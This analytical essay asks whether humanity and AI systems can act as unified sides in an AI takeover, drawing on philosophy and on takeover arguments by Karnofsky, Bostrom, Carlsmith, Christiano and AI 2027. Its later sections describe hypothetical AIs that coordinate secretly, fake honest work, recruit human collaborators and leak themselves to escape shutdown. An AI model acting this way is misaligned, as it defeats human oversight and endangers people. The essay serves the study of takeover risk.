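# Humanity's disunity and whether it can count as one side against AI

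## The question and the terms it needs

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems gain control over the future, by force or other means, and people can no longer take it back. People who write about this often describe a contest between two parties, "humanity" and "the AIs". Neither is obviously a party in the way that a country or an army is, and whether they are affects how likely a takeover is and who could prevent one.

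*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) gives a clear example of the picture. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses "powerful AI" to mean a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies. Each copy can work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people would. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks readers to suppose that one with a population of 50 million appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. A competent official would, Amodei expects, call it perhaps the most serious national security threat ever (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Amodei also compares the two parties' speeds: "for every cognitive action we can take, this country can take ten" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO worries humanity may not be mature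 enough for advanced AI*).

It is less clear who "we" are than the sentence suggests. *The Adolescence of Technology* opens with a test of the whole species, but Amodei then asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state, which makes "we" one government among many. The dangers on the adviser's list also put the AIs in different positions. The new country might be hostile and able to dominate the world militarily. It might instead follow instructions, like a country of mercenaries, and terrorists might then use some of its inhabitants to cause far more destruction than they could alone. Or a dictator or a rogue company might have built the country and now control it. The AIs fight for themselves only in the first case, and in the others some people use AI against other people.

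The doubt about the two-sided picture is that people belong to rival states, companies and political factions, and the development of AI follows those divisions. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists laboratories, technology companies, universities, nations and open-source communities among the independent actors, and concludes that none of them can coordinate the field alone. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) warns of a swarm of AI agents that behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", but the human response it proposes has to be put together in pieces: commitments by single companies, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then whatever agreement democratic governments can reach with authoritarian ones.

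AI systems have different makers and users too. Rival laboratories train their models separately, and two copies of the same model may work for companies that are suing each other. But the market is concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025. So a large share of working AI systems may have similar training and similar faults, though that doesn't mean they share any aims.

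Some commentators reject the two-sided picture outright, for different reasons. An article from the Hoover Institution calls the binary of machines and humans misleading because people still design the uses of AI. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries less about AI killing everyone than about some people using it to oppress, hurt and kill others. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, takes nearly the opposite view. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reports an interview in which Hinton spoke of "alien beings" that could threaten mankind. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Hinton has joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. The comparison with aliens conveys how unfamiliar these minds may be, but it hides the fact that AI systems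 start out working for somebody, while visitors from another planet would arrive with no prior ties to anyone on Earth.

### Takeover, misalignment and decisive strategic advantage

Takeover is a narrower idea than loss of control. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that people can lose it without any AI gaining it. If AI merely disrupted the systems people depend on, for instance, that would be a disaster but not a takeover. A takeover also need not be violent. Chin and colleagues summarise an account by Bales, who distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people: AI systems might exercise power over them (domination), undermine their power to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the main part in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Any of these could be part of a takeover if AI systems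 ended up in control and people could not reverse the change.

Some critics object that people cannot lose control because they never had it. The definition of takeover avoids most of this difficulty. It requires only that AI systems have control and that no person or group can get it back, not that humanity once steered its future as a single body. If a dictator ruled the world with obedient AI, this would not be an AI takeover because the dictator would still be in control, though the difference might matter little to everyone else.

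A misaligned AI is an AI system whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended. Chin and colleagues give the mundane example of Air Canada's chatbot, which in 2022 promised a passenger a discount that the airline's policy did not allow, presumably because it was optimising for seeming helpful. They caution that such systems have goals only "insofar as they can be said to have goals at all". The worry about takeover concerns misaligned systems that are far more capable than this chatbot, and for which power would be useful whatever their other goals.

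Under this definition, misalignment is relative to particular people, so an AI that faithfully serves a tyrant is not misaligned with the tyrant, although its goals may be terrible for everyone else. Two AI systems can also both depart from what their makers intended and still have quite different goals, so being misaligned with people does not make them aligned with each other.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else. The holder could be one AI system, a group of them, or people who control AI. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents a dilemma. An AI that could dominate humanity might do so for its own ends, but if it obeyed a group of people, that group would have unparalleled power and could subjugate everyone else. Making AI more obedient could therefore reduce the danger of an AI takeover while increasing the danger from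 the people who control it.

How large a lead has to be depends on what "everyone else" can do together. Suppose an AI system has 30 units of usable power and ten states have 10 units each. The system is three times as strong as any one state, but the ten together are more than three times as strong as the system. It lacks a decisive advantage over a working alliance of all ten, yet it might beat them one at a time, or with the help of some of them. If the system had 1,000 units, their unity would make little difference in a direct fight. Much of the disagreement about human disunity is about which of these cases to expect. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* makes a similar point from the AI's position. Classic analyses of the risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and by many routes. Without that assumption, an AI deciding whether to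 seek power faces much more complicated trade-offs.

### Three senses of "side"

A side is a party to a conflict, and the word has three senses that are easy to confuse.

A side can be a *collective agent*, a group with a procedure for forming joint aims and acting on them. The citizens of a state, for example, disagree about many things, but their government can declare war or sign a treaty, and those who voted against it still pay taxes to fund its decisions.

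A side can also be a *coalition*, a group of separate agents who coordinate for a purpose while keeping their own aims. The United States and Britain fought Germany alongside the Soviet Union in the Second World War and became its rivals soon after. Their alliance did not require them to become one agent or to agree about the postwar world.

In the weakest sense, a side is a set of beings with a shared interest, such as all the tenants of one landlord. Every tenant would gain from a lower rent, even if they have never met or organised anything. One of them may still accept a private discount in return for reporting on the neighbours.

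In an interview with GZERO Media (2025), Hinton discussed the prospect that governments might work together on the one problem of stopping AI from taking over, since that is in everyone's interest. It plausibly is in most people's interest, which makes humanity a side in the weakest sense. But a shared interest alone does not show that governments would form a coalition. Each tenant would benefit from a successful rent strike, but each would rather that the neighbours risked eviction, and some may doubt that the landlord plans to raise the rent. States considering limits on AI have comparable reasons to hold back. As for the most demanding sense, Chin and colleagues hold that humanity differs "in kind" from an organised group because it has no defined seat of authority.

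The term "the AIs" needs the same care. Many AI systems might each do better if people could not shut them down. This would be a shared interest, if it makes sense to say that AI systems have interests, but they might still be unable to find one another, agree on a plan and keep to it.

### Three questions that people run together

"Is humanity a side?" is a question about what kind of thing humanity is, and its answer can differ between the three senses.

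Whether humans or AI systems could coordinate better depends on their coordination capacity, meaning how well the members of each group can communicate, agree, keep agreements and act together. This capacity is a matter of degree and can vary with the task. AI systems that share a model and exchange messages in seconds might divide up work far faster than any human institution but be unable to hide a plan from the company that runs them. People are slower, but they have courts, armies and long practice in making treaties, and they control the electricity supply. A group can also coordinate well without being a collective agent, as the wartime alliance shows.

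The remaining issue is whether arguments for the risk of takeover depend on a particular answer to either question. The argument that a vast population of AI systems with human-level skills could overpower everybody depends on most of those systems acting together, while an argument about one overwhelmingly powerful system requires no cooperation among AIs. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* allows for both by attributing takeover-seeking to "an AI or set of AIs".

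Some routes to catastrophe need no deliberate coordination among AIs. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), systems that share models, data or instructions can make the same errors at the same time, and dependencies between institutions can then spread the damage without any AI directing it. A single action might even start a cascade, but anyone who claims this should specify the action, how the failure would spread and which barriers would have to fail. This is a good reason not to treat AI unity as a condition of every disaster. We can infer less from it about takeover, because a chain of failures can ruin people without leaving an AI in control of anything.

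### Four combinations of unity and division

People may be united or divided, and so may AI systems, which gives four combinations. "United" here means able to act together on the matter at stake, as one collective agent or as a coalition, which requires more than a shared interest.

| | United AIs | Divided AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **United people** | Two organised parties face each other, and the outcome depends mainly on their relative power. | People can set common rules and use some AI systems to check others. |
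| **Divided people** | AI systems with a joint plan can deal with states and companies one at a time and recruit some against the rest. | Groups made up of both people and AI systems compete with one another. |

The hostile version of the country of geniuses best fits the case where both populations are united, at least if the world's governments respond together. Amodei's September essay is closer to the case where united AIs face divided people, which looks like the most dangerous one for people if the two populations are otherwise similar in power. Franzen's worry belongs to the case where both are divided. That case may still be dangerous, because a single group could gain a decisive advantage with the help of its AI, and that AI might later turn out to be misaligned. The easiest case seems to be united people facing divided AIs, although one sufficiently powerful system could still defeat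 them.

The table simplifies in two ways. First, it leaves out that unity comes in degrees and can change quickly. A visible attack might bring rival governments together, and a tempting offer might split them again. Second, it treats people and AI systems as separate populations, when the groups that actually form may contain both. A person who helps an AI system gain power over other people, knowingly or not, is a *collaborator*, and even a fairly united humanity could contain some.

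No single kind of evidence settles which of these combinations describes the world. Philosophical analysis and a close reading of the arguments can show what a claim about "humanity" means and what it assumes, and bargaining models can show what follows from stated assumptions, but none of these methods can establish that the assumptions are true. History and experiments with people show how human groups have behaved under threat, but never against an opponent like advanced AI. Experiments with AI agents and the recorded incidents of 2026 show what particular systems did in particular settings, but more capable successors may behave differently. Surveys record what people say they want or would do, which can be a poor guide to how they would act under pressure or for money.

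## Whether humanity can act as one side

Humanity has the weakest claim to being a side in the most demanding of the three senses, that of a collective agent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give an influential account of what such an agent needs in their book *Group Agency* (2011). According to the summary in *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), something is an agent if and only if it has representational states, such as beliefs; motivational states, such as desires; and a capacity to process both and act on them. List and Pettit argue that companies, trade unions, governments, churches and universities can meet these conditions.

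Nearly all of the world's eight billion people presumably want the species to survive, but humanity has no way to turn their individual beliefs and desires into beliefs and desires of its own. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has proposed a way to skip this step, which is to list what the individuals think and treat the list as the group's opinion. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, objects that such a list doesn't determine what the group will do, and cites a problem that Pettit calls the discursive dilemma. Suppose that three states agree to switch off an AI system if and only if it is dangerous and switching it off would work.

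| | Is it dangerous? | Would switching it off work? | Switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **State B** | Yes | No | No |
| **State C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

The states switch the system off if they vote on the first two questions and draw the conclusion, but they leave it running if they vote directly on the third. We can't tell from their opinions about the system which vote should count. Asking which procedure they prefer doesn't help, because they would need another procedure to combine those answers. Unlike a parliament, humanity has no rules that settle this in advance, so there may be no fact about what humanity thinks should happen.

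The capacity to act is a further problem. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, is sympathetic to the idea that a civilisation can be an agent, but concedes that the world's institutions have too little control over what people collectively do, because the system of states is "semi-anarchic". Sandberg also points to successful global coordination, including the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. But each government decided for itself whether to join these treaties, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaties are better evidence that states can form large coalitions than that humanity is an agent.

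### Ord's case for treating humanity as an agent

In *The precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity lacks the "maturity, coordination and foresight" to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover. He still treats humanity as an agent, but one with poor judgement, like an adolescent. In a passage that Sandberg quotes, he looks at "humanity itself as a group agent, comprising all of us over all time", and asks about its virtues and vices, such as patience or imprudence.

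In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, Ord (2020) grants that humanity "is not a coherent agent", since people disagree deeply and constantly compete. But Ord argues that this is true of all collective agents, and we still speak of a company's interests or a country's priorities.

This answers the objection that humans disagree, but not the objection that humanity has no procedure for making binding decisions. A company's directors may quarrel for months, but the board's vote then binds the company, including the directors who lost. Ord's choice of members is also a problem because it includes the hundred billion people who have died and the generations not yet born. They may have interests that we ought to respect, but they cannot take part in a decision or a fight.

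Ord may not need humanity to be a real agent for his purposes. *The precipice* allows that talk of humanity's virtues could simply be a useful way to diagnose weaknesses, and the essay uses the perspective of humanity to ask what people could accomplish together and what responsibilities they share. Such talk does more harm in a forecast, because predicting that "humanity would respond" to a hostile AI assumes that humanity can act as one, which is in doubt.

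Sandberg defends a stronger view against the objection that individuals make choices but the species only follows social and economic laws, much as the motions of gas molecules average out into a steady pressure. Following Karl Popper, Sandberg replies that nobody can predict new ideas, and that a few people's ideas can change the whole system. The Bretton Woods monetary order, for example, came out of one meeting of particular people in 1944. This is a good reply to determinism, but it doesn't show that humanity chose the result, and Sandberg's own remarks about markets suggest why. A market can produce general prosperity without any collective reflection, because the traders' self-interested choices happen to add up that way. Competition to build more capable AI may be a similar process, in which many people contribute to a worse result that nobody chose.

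### Responsibility for failing to organise

People may be to blame for not having a way to act together. In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held argued that a random collection of individuals can be morally responsible. In her best-known example, a few passengers in a subway car watch one person beat up another. In Schmid's version (*Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, 2016), the attacker could defeat any one passenger but not two of them together. No passenger has a duty to step in alone, and they all do nothing.

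Held starts from the principle that people are responsible for an act only if they are aware of what kind of act it is. In an obvious emergency, the passengers together are aware enough that we can blame the collection for not acting as a group, and every member shares the blame, perhaps unequally. Held adds that in some cases all the members are responsible for not forming an organised group, though none is responsible for failing to do what such a group should have done.

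Schmid objects that one passenger might have begged the others for help and got no answer. The collection still failed, even though this member did nothing wrong. A government that pressed for a treaty on AI and found no partners would be in a similar position. The philosopher Stanley Bates pointed out in 1971 that the groups in Held's examples already have an informal decision procedure, since their members can discuss what to do. Petersson imagines a person trapped under a girder that any two people could lift. Every pair of people who didn't lift it made the same causal difference, but we blame only those who could have helped and knowingly didn't.

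These objections apply more strongly to eight billion strangers than to the passengers in Held's subway car. Most people have never considered what humanity should do about AI and have no way to discuss it with everyone else. The heads of the leading AI companies and of a few governments are much more like Held's passengers, because they know of one another and can talk.

Wringe argues in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* that everyone in the world can have obligations collectively. Wringe grants that the world's population is probably not a collective agent, but denies that only agents can have obligations. If "ought" implies "can", the population only needs to be able to become an agent, and people create new agents whenever they found a corporation. We then address the population's obligations to individuals, much as we ask parents, rather than their young children, to keep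 the children quiet in a theatre. Individuals don't have the same duty as the group. In Wringe's example, the German people may have had a duty in 1945 to hold members of the Nazi regime legally liable. No German could do that alone, but each might have had a duty to help build a state with working courts.

Other versions of the argument don't depend on a future agent. Schwenkenbecher argues in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* that people in unstructured groups can hold duties jointly, provided they are capable of joint action. Wringe (2020) argues that the usual form of "ought implies can" doesn't suit things that people do together without being a single agent.

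If any of these arguments succeeds, people can have a duty to organise against a takeover even though humanity is not yet organised. But having this duty doesn't mean they would manage it in time. Two passengers can organise with a nod in a few seconds, while a treaty with inspections can take years.

### Schmitt and the missing enemy

A coalition requires less of its members than a collective agent does, but they still need a reason to unite. For Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, the decisive reason is an enemy. *The Concept of the Political* (Schmitt 1932) argues that a religious, economic or moral division becomes political once it is strong enough to sort people into friends and enemies who might really kill one another. On this view, a church that can lead its members into a war, or forbid them to fight in one, is already a political entity.

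Schmitt argues that humanity cannot be a political entity, because a political entity presupposes an enemy and any enemy would also be human. Humanity cannot wage war, he writes, because it has no enemy, "at least not on this planet". He adds that even a completely unified world economy would connect people only as a building connects its tenants or a bus its passengers.

Schmitt's argument assumes that humanity has no enemy on this planet, and a hostile AI system would make that assumption false. If Schmitt's bus passengers had a common attacker, they would be in the position of Held's subway passengers. A war of humanity would then be conceivable, but people would still have to form the coalition. Schmitt's criterion is whether they have really grouped themselves into friends and enemies. Humanity would need some power to stop its members from dealing with the other side, as a state at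 war can. Schmitt also warns that when part of a population declares that it no longer recognises enemies, it may in effect join them.

A hostile AI might be harder to separate from people than a foreign army is. It could run on computers in some country, belong to a company there and still do useful work for millions of customers. If another government bombed the data centre, it would be attacking that country and so would have a human enemy. The opponent is clearly non-human only once the AI has broken with all its owners and users, and by then it may be too strong for a coalition to stop.

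Schmitt also argues, adapting a phrase of the anarchist Proudhon, that "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat". In his view, a state that fights in humanity's name takes a universal concept for itself and denies it to its opponent, whom it can then treat as an outlaw from humanity.

This point would mostly still hold if humanity faced a non-human enemy, because a common threat need not end rivalry among people. A government could say that limits on a rival's AI protect humanity while exempting its own laboratories. A company could lobby for safety rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Either could accuse its critics of betraying humanity.

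Schmitt's phrase is too strong as a general claim about motives, though. The countries that eradicated smallpox could truthfully say they were acting for humanity. It is reasonable to check whether people who invoke humanity accept the limits they ask of others. Schmitt was also hardly neutral. In the book, he attacks the League of Nations and holds that all political concepts are directed at a particular conflict, which presumably includes his own concepts.

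### Whether everyone would lose

Even if humanity is neither an agent nor a coalition, it could be a side in the weakest sense if everyone stood to lose from an AI takeover. A takeover that killed everybody would nearly meet this condition. The main exception would be people who think AI should replace us. But a takeover could also leave people alive, and then the losses might be very uneven.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales argues that AI systems might seek power over people partly because human labour is useful to them. They might use force, or they might become rich and pay wages, which wouldn't necessarily stop their employees from leading good lives and could even help. Bales expects power over people to be worth seeking only in a middle range of capability, where AI systems can acquire it but still have something to gain from human work or to fear from human resistance.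 The scope of their goals also matters, because a system that wants as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, has a reason to extract all the work it can and suppress even minor interference.

Whether a person loses from an AI takeover also depends on what they would have had without it. As Bales notes, a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society is different from the loss of democratic control. Suppose we rate lives from 0 (death) to 10. Without a takeover, a political prisoner expects a 2 and a citizen of a rich democracy expects an 8. Under AI rule, either would get a 5 if they survived. If the chance that the takeover kills everyone is *p*, each can expect 5(1 − *p*) from it. The citizen loses whatever *p* is, but the prisoner gains if *p* is below 0.6, because 5(1 − *p*) is then greater than 2.

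These numbers are invented, but they show how much the claim of a shared interest depends on how likely a takeover is to cause extinction. If it would very probably kill everyone, the prisoner and the citizen both have reason to oppose it. Someone who thinks people would probably survive has much less reason to assume that the worst-off share this interest with the best-off. An AI could also widen the gap by offering some people more than a 5.

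### Whose control is at stake

The meaning of "human control" also depends on which people it refers to. Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so one group can be in control while another has lost it. They examine three nested scales: individuals, coordinated groups and humanity. For individuals, they cite trials in which people solved 57% of a set of fraction problems after losing access to an AI assistant, compared with 73% for people who had never had one. For groups, they discuss an American general's use of ChatGPT for leadership decisions, which came to light in 2025. Neither case shows that humanity has lost control.

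AI has taken over from humanity as a whole only if every human group has lost control. If a company can no longer shut down its own model, the company has lost control, but a government might still cut the power. If every state and company but one has lost control, a human group still rules, as in the case of the dictator with obedient AI.

Bales sets a similar threshold for disenfranchisement, since even the "dictatorial whims of a single human" would count as human influence over civilisation. A promise that humans will stay in control could therefore be kept even if nearly all humans had no say.

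Under Chin and colleagues' definition, a group that cannot come together to choose goals is not in control, and humanity can rarely do this. Sandberg's account suggests that an AI takeover could still end humanity's chance of becoming an autonomous agent. Humanity's capacity for autonomy is questionable now, but its norms and institutions might develop into such an agent, perhaps with aligned AI helping to coordinate it.

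### The same tests applied to "the AIs"

A thousand copies of one model, working on a joint plan and controlled by a single program, might meet List and Pettit's conditions more easily than many companies do. The world's AI systems as a group don't meet those conditions, because they have no common procedure for deciding what they will all do. Bales also points out that it is unclear how to count AI systems, since a thousand running copies might be a thousand systems or one. Counting them as one system doesn't show that they would act together.

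Schmitt's conceptual obstacle doesn't apply to AI systems, because they would have a possible enemy outside their own kind, but they would still have to form a coalition. Bales thinks this depends on whether they can do the reasoning that cooperation requires, whether people have anything to offer them, and whether they can cooperate better with one another than with people. If several systems compete and none has a decisive strategic advantage, people might be able to ally with some of them against the others.

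AI systems would not all share an interest in taking over, either. Who governs matters to a system whose goal is to make unlimited money, but it hardly matters to one whose only goal is to give good advice on a single share trade within the next minute, unless seizing control were so easy that it helped even with that.

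## What takeover arguments assume about human and AI unity

Writers who warn of an AI takeover differ considerably in how much cooperation they expect among AI systems and among people. Some state these assumptions, while others only imply them through the plot of a scenario.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, is among the most explicit about assuming that AI systems would act together. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022), he asks the reader to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people consistently build AI systems that coordinate with one another to overthrow humanity. He sets aside whether AI systems would want to do this and concludes that they could succeed, even against the combined forces of the whole world.

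This argument doesn't require AIs to be more intelligent than people. Karnofsky supposes that around 2036 a developer trains a system that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Adapting estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training takes 10³⁰ computer operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Equivalently, it could run roughly 300 million copies for a year each, which is about 6% of the world's working-age population of five billion and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had, so Karnofsky thinks their population could soon reach billions.

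The result depends heavily on the inputs. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be 30 million copies. One reader objected that a developer who had spent 99% of its budget on training could not afford to run many copies. Karnofsky replied that such a valuable system would probably attract at least as much money again, and that computing keeps getting cheaper. But even 30 million skilled workers with a single plan would be formidable, so the assumption that they act together matters more than the exact count.

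Karnofsky offers little support for that assumption. In a footnote, he suggests that the AIs could open email accounts and write to each other. A critic replied that overseers might read the mailboxes too, or pose as an AI and ask about the plan. Karnofsky also considers the hope that AI systems owned by many companies and governments would keep each other in check. He answers that if the AIs have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate, only the total numbers and resources of AIs and humans matter. This is plausible, but it doesn't address what happens if the AIs aren't willing to coordinate.

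The title implies that humanity is fully united, but in the details of the story it isn't. If people discovered the plan early, they could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers. The AIs therefore need what Karnofsky calls a headquarters, where they can run safely and build weapons. They might hide it on a company's own servers by faking the signs of honest work. Otherwise they recruit people through deception, threats or promises of good treatment later, and have them rent servers and buy property. They might also make a deal with a government. Other people then hesitate to attack, partly because they can't tell how serious the threat is.

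The argument therefore has two stages. In the first, most of the routes Karnofsky describes depend on human collaborators or human hesitation. In the second, the AIs have a secure base and enough weapons, and they might defeat even a united humanity. If people were united from the start and knew what was happening, they might never let the AIs reach the second stage.

Karnofsky also imagines a world in which people run very few of these systems. A single escaped AI could then break into some servers, recruit a few helpers and earn money to pay for more copies of itself. This scenario requires much less agreement among AIs because they would all be copies of one system, although the copies might still come to pursue different goals.

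Critics object that the post leaves out geopolitics. At the 2021 price of roughly a dollar for 10¹⁷ operations, the training run would have cost $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world's annual output. It should cost less by 2036, but a government would probably still pay for the project and direct it. Rival governments might see the project as a threat to their existence, and might have their own versions within six months to two years. Both sides would then have reason to put their AIs to work on weapons and the control of territory, at secret, well-defended sites.

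This objection doesn't clearly make a takeover less likely. AI systems trained by rival militaries to fight each other would presumably find it harder to unite than copies inside one company. But a secret site with its own power supply and protection against missiles would already have most of what an AI headquarters needs.

### One system that outgrows everyone

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for a danger that requires no cooperation among AIs. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, restates its core argument as a series of propositions about a single system. The system's intelligence *I* grows at the rate

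dI/dt = O/R

where *O* is the effort and skill that go into improving it and *R* is how hard it is to improve. If the system does much of this work itself, *O* rises as *I* rises. As long as *R* stays low, growth then speeds up until the system has a decisive strategic advantage.

Fast growth turns a small lead in time into a large lead in ability. Suppose two projects' AI systems double in ability at the same rate, and one project is six months ahead. The leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if doubling takes a year, but 64 times as capable if doubling takes a month. With the larger lead, it has little need of allies. Bostrom expects such a system to disable the competing projects and form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. He argues that the factors that might hold back a human organisation with a similar lead would restrain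 an AI less.

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) accepts much of this reasoning but disputes that any system must gain a large enough lead. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) describes one way to prevent such a lead, in which people recognise the danger and agree on treaties that halt progress before any system has a decisive advantage. Human unity might make no difference against Bostrom's superintelligence, but it could keep anyone from building one in the first place.

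The main argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) doesn't depend on AIs uniting. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that one superintelligence is enough to kill everyone, and their illustrative story follows a single AI, called Sable. Yudkowsky also holds that superintelligences would cooperate with each other and not with humanity. Human division matters in their argument because, as "anyone" in the title implies, a single project anywhere could doom the world. Nearly all countries could abstain and still not be safe, so Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international ban.

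### Many systems, with or without a plan

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith denies that the danger requires one dominant AI. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) compares the position people could end up in with that of chimpanzees today. No single person or institution rules the world, and human groups compete fiercely, but chimpanzees have no power over what happens. People could be similarly powerless if most of the strongest AI systems sought power in unintended ways and drove most economic and scientific growth.

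Carlsmith's report lists coordination among the ways AI systems might gain power, alongside hacking, money and human labour. Copies of a system may coordinate much better than human groups can, and even systems with fairly different goals might work together against people. But Carlsmith treats this as a possible advantage rather than a premise. He also recognises that people gain from organising, so an AI that outperforms the best individual workers may still lose to the best human groups, especially if they have good technology and AI systems of their own.

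A later essay, *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024), makes these differences more exact by distinguishing kinds of decisive strategic advantage:

- With a *unilateral* advantage, one AI could take over without the help of any other.
- With a *coordination* advantage, a set of AIs could take over by working together, and they are able to do so.
- With a *correlation* advantage, a set of AIs would disempower nearly everyone if they all sought power during the same period, even without coordinating. Carlsmith separates short periods from long ones, because a longer period gives people more time to notice each case and correct it.

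Guarding against a unilateral advantage can create a coordination advantage. Suppose that only AI systems B, C and D are strong enough to restrain system A. People are safe from A alone, but the four together might overpower them. Carlsmith adds that the four may still be unable to coordinate if people monitor all their communications. Monitoring would not remove the danger of correlation. A war might give many AIs a reason to grab power at once, or one AI's open revolt might persuade others to join in the hope of sharing what it gains.

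Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, had already described a catastrophe of this kind in *What failure looks like* (2019). In its slower form, people use AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure, and the measures gradually diverge from what people want. For example, a police force might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. In the more sudden form, training produces some systems that seek influence, which behave well while that gains them influence. Then a shock such as a war or a serious cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures. Once people can no longer recover, the systems have no reason to keep behaving well. They need no common plan, and could even be fighting one another.

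Christiano's argument depends partly on rivalry between states. He expects that some states may "really put on the brakes" but will quickly fall behind economically and militarily. A united humanity could slow down without any state falling behind a rival. But he also expects real uncertainty about whether anything is wrong, since people will be getting richer for a while and there may be no clear moment when the trouble starts, so even a united humanity might agree on the wrong measures.

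In a comment on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman warns readers not to assume that the scenario involves no military force. He argues that if AI systems come to control the military power that matters, humanity could not fight back "even if unified". At that point the scenario resembles Karnofsky's second stage, except that the AIs have reached it without conspiring.

### The deals in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts rival AIs on opposite sides of a contest between countries. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, races against a Chinese one, DeepCent. OpenBrain's AI becomes misaligned, and the story then splits into two endings.

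In the ending where the race continues, the American AI uses competition with China as an excuse for ever wider deployment. By 2029 both countries have built up advanced weapons and use their AIs to help negotiate a peace. The agreement is really a bargain between the two superintelligences, and it produces a new system, Consensus-1, that inherits distorted values from both. In 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.

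In the other ending, the United States slows down and builds an AI aligned with a small committee of officials and company leaders. China's AI is still misaligned but weaker, and it agrees to cooperate with the American side in exchange for resources in deep space.

In *AI 2027*, the Chinese AI joins another AI against people in one ending and makes a deal with people and their AI in the other. The scenario assumes that superintelligences with different aims can reach bargains and keep them, even when they come from hostile countries, but it does not treat AI systems as natural allies.

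*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variant from the same group, pays more attention to division on both sides. OpenBrain's misaligned system, Agent-4, expects its makers to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. It then merges with the leading Chinese AI, Deep-1, into a single entity of hundreds of thousands of copies, so that neither can betray the other. Meanwhile Elara-3, an AI from a rival American company, tests Agent-4 and grows more confident that it is misaligned. Agent-4 casts enough suspicion on Elara-3 to leave the human experts unsure, but the president still orders the shutdown.

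Agent-4 next leaks itself onto the internet and contacts the leaders of several dozen countries. It admits that they shouldn't fully trust it, but argues that they should trust the United States even less, because the Americans are about to dominate the world. This may work because these countries already fear being left behind. People in this scenario have a useful witness because the AIs are divided, but Agent-4 can still turn to other countries because humanity is divided too.

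### From AI power to human disempowerment

All these arguments also need to show that if AI systems gain power, people will lose it. Bales argues that this doesn't follow automatically, and that thinking it does confuses two kinds of power. Gaining power *over* someone takes power away from them, at least when it is illegitimate. But someone can gain power *to* do things without anyone else losing power. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and leaves other people more capable too. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power, because it helps with almost any goal, is about power to do things. Takeover arguments must also show that AI systems would use this power to control people or would take resources that people need.

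Bales also says that numerous and capable AI systems might be able to seize power "at least if they could coordinate". Even AIs with modest goals might sign a binding contract to take over and then serve every signatory's goals, but Bales thinks this relies on strong assumptions about how powerful the AIs are and how well they can coordinate.

Bales also suggests, more hopefully, that AIs may prefer trade to force because people would retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled. This assumes people are united enough that the AIs could not deal with countries one at a time. But the assumption need not be very demanding, since a single state with weapons the AIs could not disable might be enough to deter them.

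### Relaxing the assumptions

The table sets out what each argument assumes and how it changes if the assumption is false.

| Argument | AI unity assumed | Human unity assumed | If AIs are less united | If people are more or less united |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Full, by stipulation | Full in the final fight, but not before it | Much weaker | Stronger if people are divided |
| Bostrom | None, since one system is enough | None | Unchanged if one system is far ahead | United people might prevent the lead |
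| Yudkowsky and Soares | None, since one system is enough | Too little to stop every builder | Unchanged | A complete ban would block it |
| Carlsmith's report | Helpful but not required | Partial | Somewhat weaker | Weaker if developers show restraint together |
| Christiano | None, only correlated behaviour | Partial, since states compete | Little change | Weaker if states slow down together and see the problem |
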